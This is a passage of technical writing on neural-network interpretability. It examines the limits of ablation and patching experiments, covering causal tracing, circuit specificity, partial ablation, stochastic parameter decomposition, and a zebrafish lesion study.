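The additive theory assumes that removing one carrier leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. To see how much this matters, Khemais ablated 39 different sets of carriers in five networks. The more the carriers interacted, the less often the theory predicted the ablated network's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 sets, a cut-off on interaction size seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it failed for 9 of the 39, and Khemais withdrew the claim. The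 39 tests show when the theory fails, but not how often patching and ablation disagree in practice.

Even a clear patching result may not show where to intervene. Causal tracing is a patching method for finding where a language model stores a fact. Researchers corrupt the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, and then restore the original activation of one component at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that causal tracing did not predict where editing the fact would work best.

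They note that many earlier studies checked a location by making an edit there and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed as intended. Success at one location doesn't show that it is the best or only place for the edit, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. To establish any of this, a researcher has to make the same edit at other locations.

### Specificity

A unit may be necessary for a task only because it is necessary for everything the network does. This seems to be true of many of the attention heads and MLP layers studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. When EAP-IG was used to find the circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. The average overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The neuron circuits were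 much more specific to their tasks, but in Gemma-2-2B, four tasks still lost between 26% and 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were ablated.

Control tasks rule out only the alternatives they test. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrated this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. But removing some transistors stopped only one game, so one could conclude from these tests that the processor has "Donkey Kong transistors".

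Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, not specific to any game. A transistor probably looks specific to Donkey Kong because that game uses an operation that the other two don't. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for example by making the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. The equivalent for a neural network would be to use control tasks that differ from the main task in a single operation.

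A network's errors after an ablation can also mislead researchers about a unit's function. In one of Khemais's networks, removing one attention head made the network decode 93% of the plain keys, as if they were in code. When Khemais also removed an MLP layer, the network instead read 98% of the coded keys as plain. The first result suggests that the head prevents decoding, but the second suggests that the head and the MLP layer carry it out.

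### Information about M

Ablating a unit can change how the output depends on M even if the unit carries no information about M. The gate that opens and closes independently of M is one example. Another is a unit with a constant activation, because zeroing it can push every score across a threshold. A researcher has to record a unit's activations to find out whether it carries information about M.

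If a unit carries information about a variable M, the next step is to test whether removing the unit does harm because that information is lost. A researcher can shuffle the unit's activations among inputs with the same value of M, which preserves what the unit reveals about M by itself and destroys the rest of its signal. If the shuffle does as much harm as ordinary resample ablation, there is no sign that the harm comes from losing the unit's own information about M. She can also patch the unit's activation between inputs that differ in M and in as little else as possible, and check whether the output changes to match the patched-in value of M.

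### Units with no effect

If removing a unit has no effect, another unit may have supplied the same information or compensated for the loss, and only a joint ablation would reveal that. It may also be that the measured outcome could not have changed much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Gemma-2-2B answered 51% of true-or-false logic questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy much.

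A group can also look unimportant because the units that matter vary between inputs. On the names task, the researchers ablated the 256 sparse autoencoder features that were in the circuit on at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

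Removing a unit completely can miss an effect that partial removal would reveal. Suppose a unit's activation a is 1 and the output is 2|a − 0.5|, which equals 1. Zero ablation leaves the output at 1, but halving the activation lowers it to 0.

Research on parameter decomposition sets a stricter standard, which would catch this case. The aim is to split a network's weights into components, only a few of which matter for any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, assign each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, and multiply the component by

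m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. The network's output has to stay approximately the same for every possible choice of r across all the components. A component with an importance of 0 must therefore tolerate removal by any amount, in any combination with the other unimportant components.

This standard also covers interactions. If the network needs only one of two copies of a component, at least one of them must count as important. If two components cancel each other, both count as important, because removing only one changes the output.

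Nobody can test every combination of partial removals, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey sampled combinations at random in toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied random sampling to a language model with 67 million parameters and also searched for the most damaging combinations. On average, 205 of about 10,000 active components had any importance at a given position in the text. Random partial removal of the unimportant components raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84.

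The search for damaging combinations produced much larger effects. The KL divergence between the predictions of the original and ablated models was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160, so the components fell far short of the strict standard. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness to such a search is necessarily desirable, but the result shows that a few random ablations can reveal little about the worst case.

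### Ablation as a standard for observational measures

No measure can agree perfectly with every kind of ablation, because different kinds rank the same units differently. Zero and counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.590 in GPT-2 small, so a measure that matched one ranking perfectly would have a correlation of 0.590 with the other. The highest correlation a single ranking could have with both is √((1 + 0.590)/2), or 0.89.

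The carrier example suggests that mean ablation and patching are fairer tests of mutual information than zero ablation. Zero ablation removes a unit's level as well as its variation, and mutual information doesn't depend on the level. The effects of mean ablation and patching depend only on how the activation varies. In the example, mean ablation changes the score by ¾, half the change from patching.

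Studies that used zero ablation, such as Kadir and colleagues', may therefore have underestimated how well a unit's information predicts the effect of removing its signal. The problem is probably smaller in ReLU networks, where zero is a common activation. And if the goal is to predict the effect of pruning, a measure that doesn't predict the effect of zero ablation is inadequate.

Ablation results can be ambiguous in living brains too. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues (2018) recorded nearly all the neurons of larval zebrafish and destroyed small groups whose activity tracked swimming. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. But destroying an area that researchers thought was important for swimming and posture made the fish swim more often. The neurons there may normally suppress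 swimming, or other neurons may have overcompensated for their loss. Researchers would need more lesions, alone and in combination, to distinguish these explanations.

Ablations can be used to train a predictor as well as to test one. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network for each component to predict its importance from a single measure of how strongly the component responds to the input. The predictors learned from random ablations, but once trained they need only the network's ordinary activations. The method recovered the known mechanisms of the toy models. However, training adjusted the components and their predictors together, so the result doesn't show that a predictor would work equally well for an ordinary neuron.
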